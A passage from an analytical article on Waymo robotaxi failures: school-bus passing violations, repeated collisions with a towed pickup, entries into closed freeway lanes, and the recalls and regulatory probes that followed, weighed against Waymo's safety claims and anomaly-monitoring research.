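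Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on the regulator's filing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix.

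That majority doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and almost a year between the update and the query. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 spread over the year after it, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.6. But The Straits Times also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March 2026. If all 30 had happened before March, the later rate would have been about 2 a week, close to the earlier one. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

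Some later violations may also have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no. The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

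In this incident, the car stopped and sent the right question, but the fallback failed because a person gave the wrong answer. A better input monitor would not have changed the outcome. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, so being better than human drivers around school buses, as Waymo claimed to be in December 2025, may be a low bar.

The bus also had cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arms. Few other traffic violations are recorded so reliably, so school-bus cases may be over-represented in the public record. NHTSA has not yet determined why the violations continued.

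### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards in the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

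Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which made the software predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the recall report, the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo has not said where the software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have treated the pickup as a vehicle moving under its own power, which would normally travel in roughly the direction it faced.

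This incident is a more plausible example of distribution shift than the flood, the power cut or the school buses. A monitor that scored only the objects in the image might have missed it, because pickups and tow trucks are both common. The way they moved together was unusual, and the car could observe that directly. A monitor like Guo and Su's, which compares each predicted path with the path the other vehicle then takes, might have accumulated evidence within a few seconds. Their detector needed about 17 time steps in its experiments, so whether it would have helped here depends on how long the car had been tracking the truck. Waymo does not report that time, or whether the prediction errors triggered any response.

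The second collision was a fleet problem because both cars ran software with the same weakness, so both could hit the same truck. An alert to nearby cars after the first collision might have prevented the second, but Waymo has not said when its staff learned of the first. The two collisions are weak evidence about how often such trucks appear, because both involved the same one.

Waymo updated the software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February. It called the situation exceptionally rare. At the time, its vehicles had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver. By October 2025, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up about every five weeks.

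### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden police officer

The newest recalls, from November 2026, followed an earlier attempt to fix a similar problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, so these failures were clustered too. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zone or gave higher priority to avoiding other hazards. A better monitor might help with recognition, but it would do little about priorities, because the software could recognise the zone and still drive in.

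Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway service. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article on the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered a closed area on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes.

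The other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic. In May, a car correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, it drove on and hit another vehicle. A monitor that scores one frame at a time would probably not have flagged the scene, because a clear junction is ordinary. The car needed to store the officer's instruction after the officer was out of view. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

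### Waymo's published methods and safety record

Waymo describes several ways of handling unfamiliar situations in its posts and recall reports. A car can slow down, apply a cautious default such as the four-way stop, or send a question to a remote worker. The company can exclude roads or weather conditions, and it uses field monitoring to look for patterns across the fleet. After the June update, cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The documents don't describe an anomaly score or give a threshold, false-alarm rate or detection rate, so outsiders can't compare Waymo's monitoring with the methods in the research literature.

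The incidents also need to be weighed against the amount of driving Waymo does, which is more than half a million trips a week. The Los Angeles Times reported the company's claim, based on its own data from 170 million miles without a human driver, that it is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. In December 2025, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The car in the San Antonio flood was empty, and Waymo reported no injuries from the incident with the towed truck. In a more serious case, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

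A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in unusual conditions. If 1% of miles were driven in such conditions, and crashes were ten times as frequent there as elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only 9%. The pedestrian figure also leaves out incidents in which cars blocked fire engines or illegally passed school buses. The number of violations per stopped bus encountered would be a more useful measure of the school-bus problem. Waymo says it analysed rates of school-bus events before deciding on the 2025 recall, but its report gives only the number of citations.
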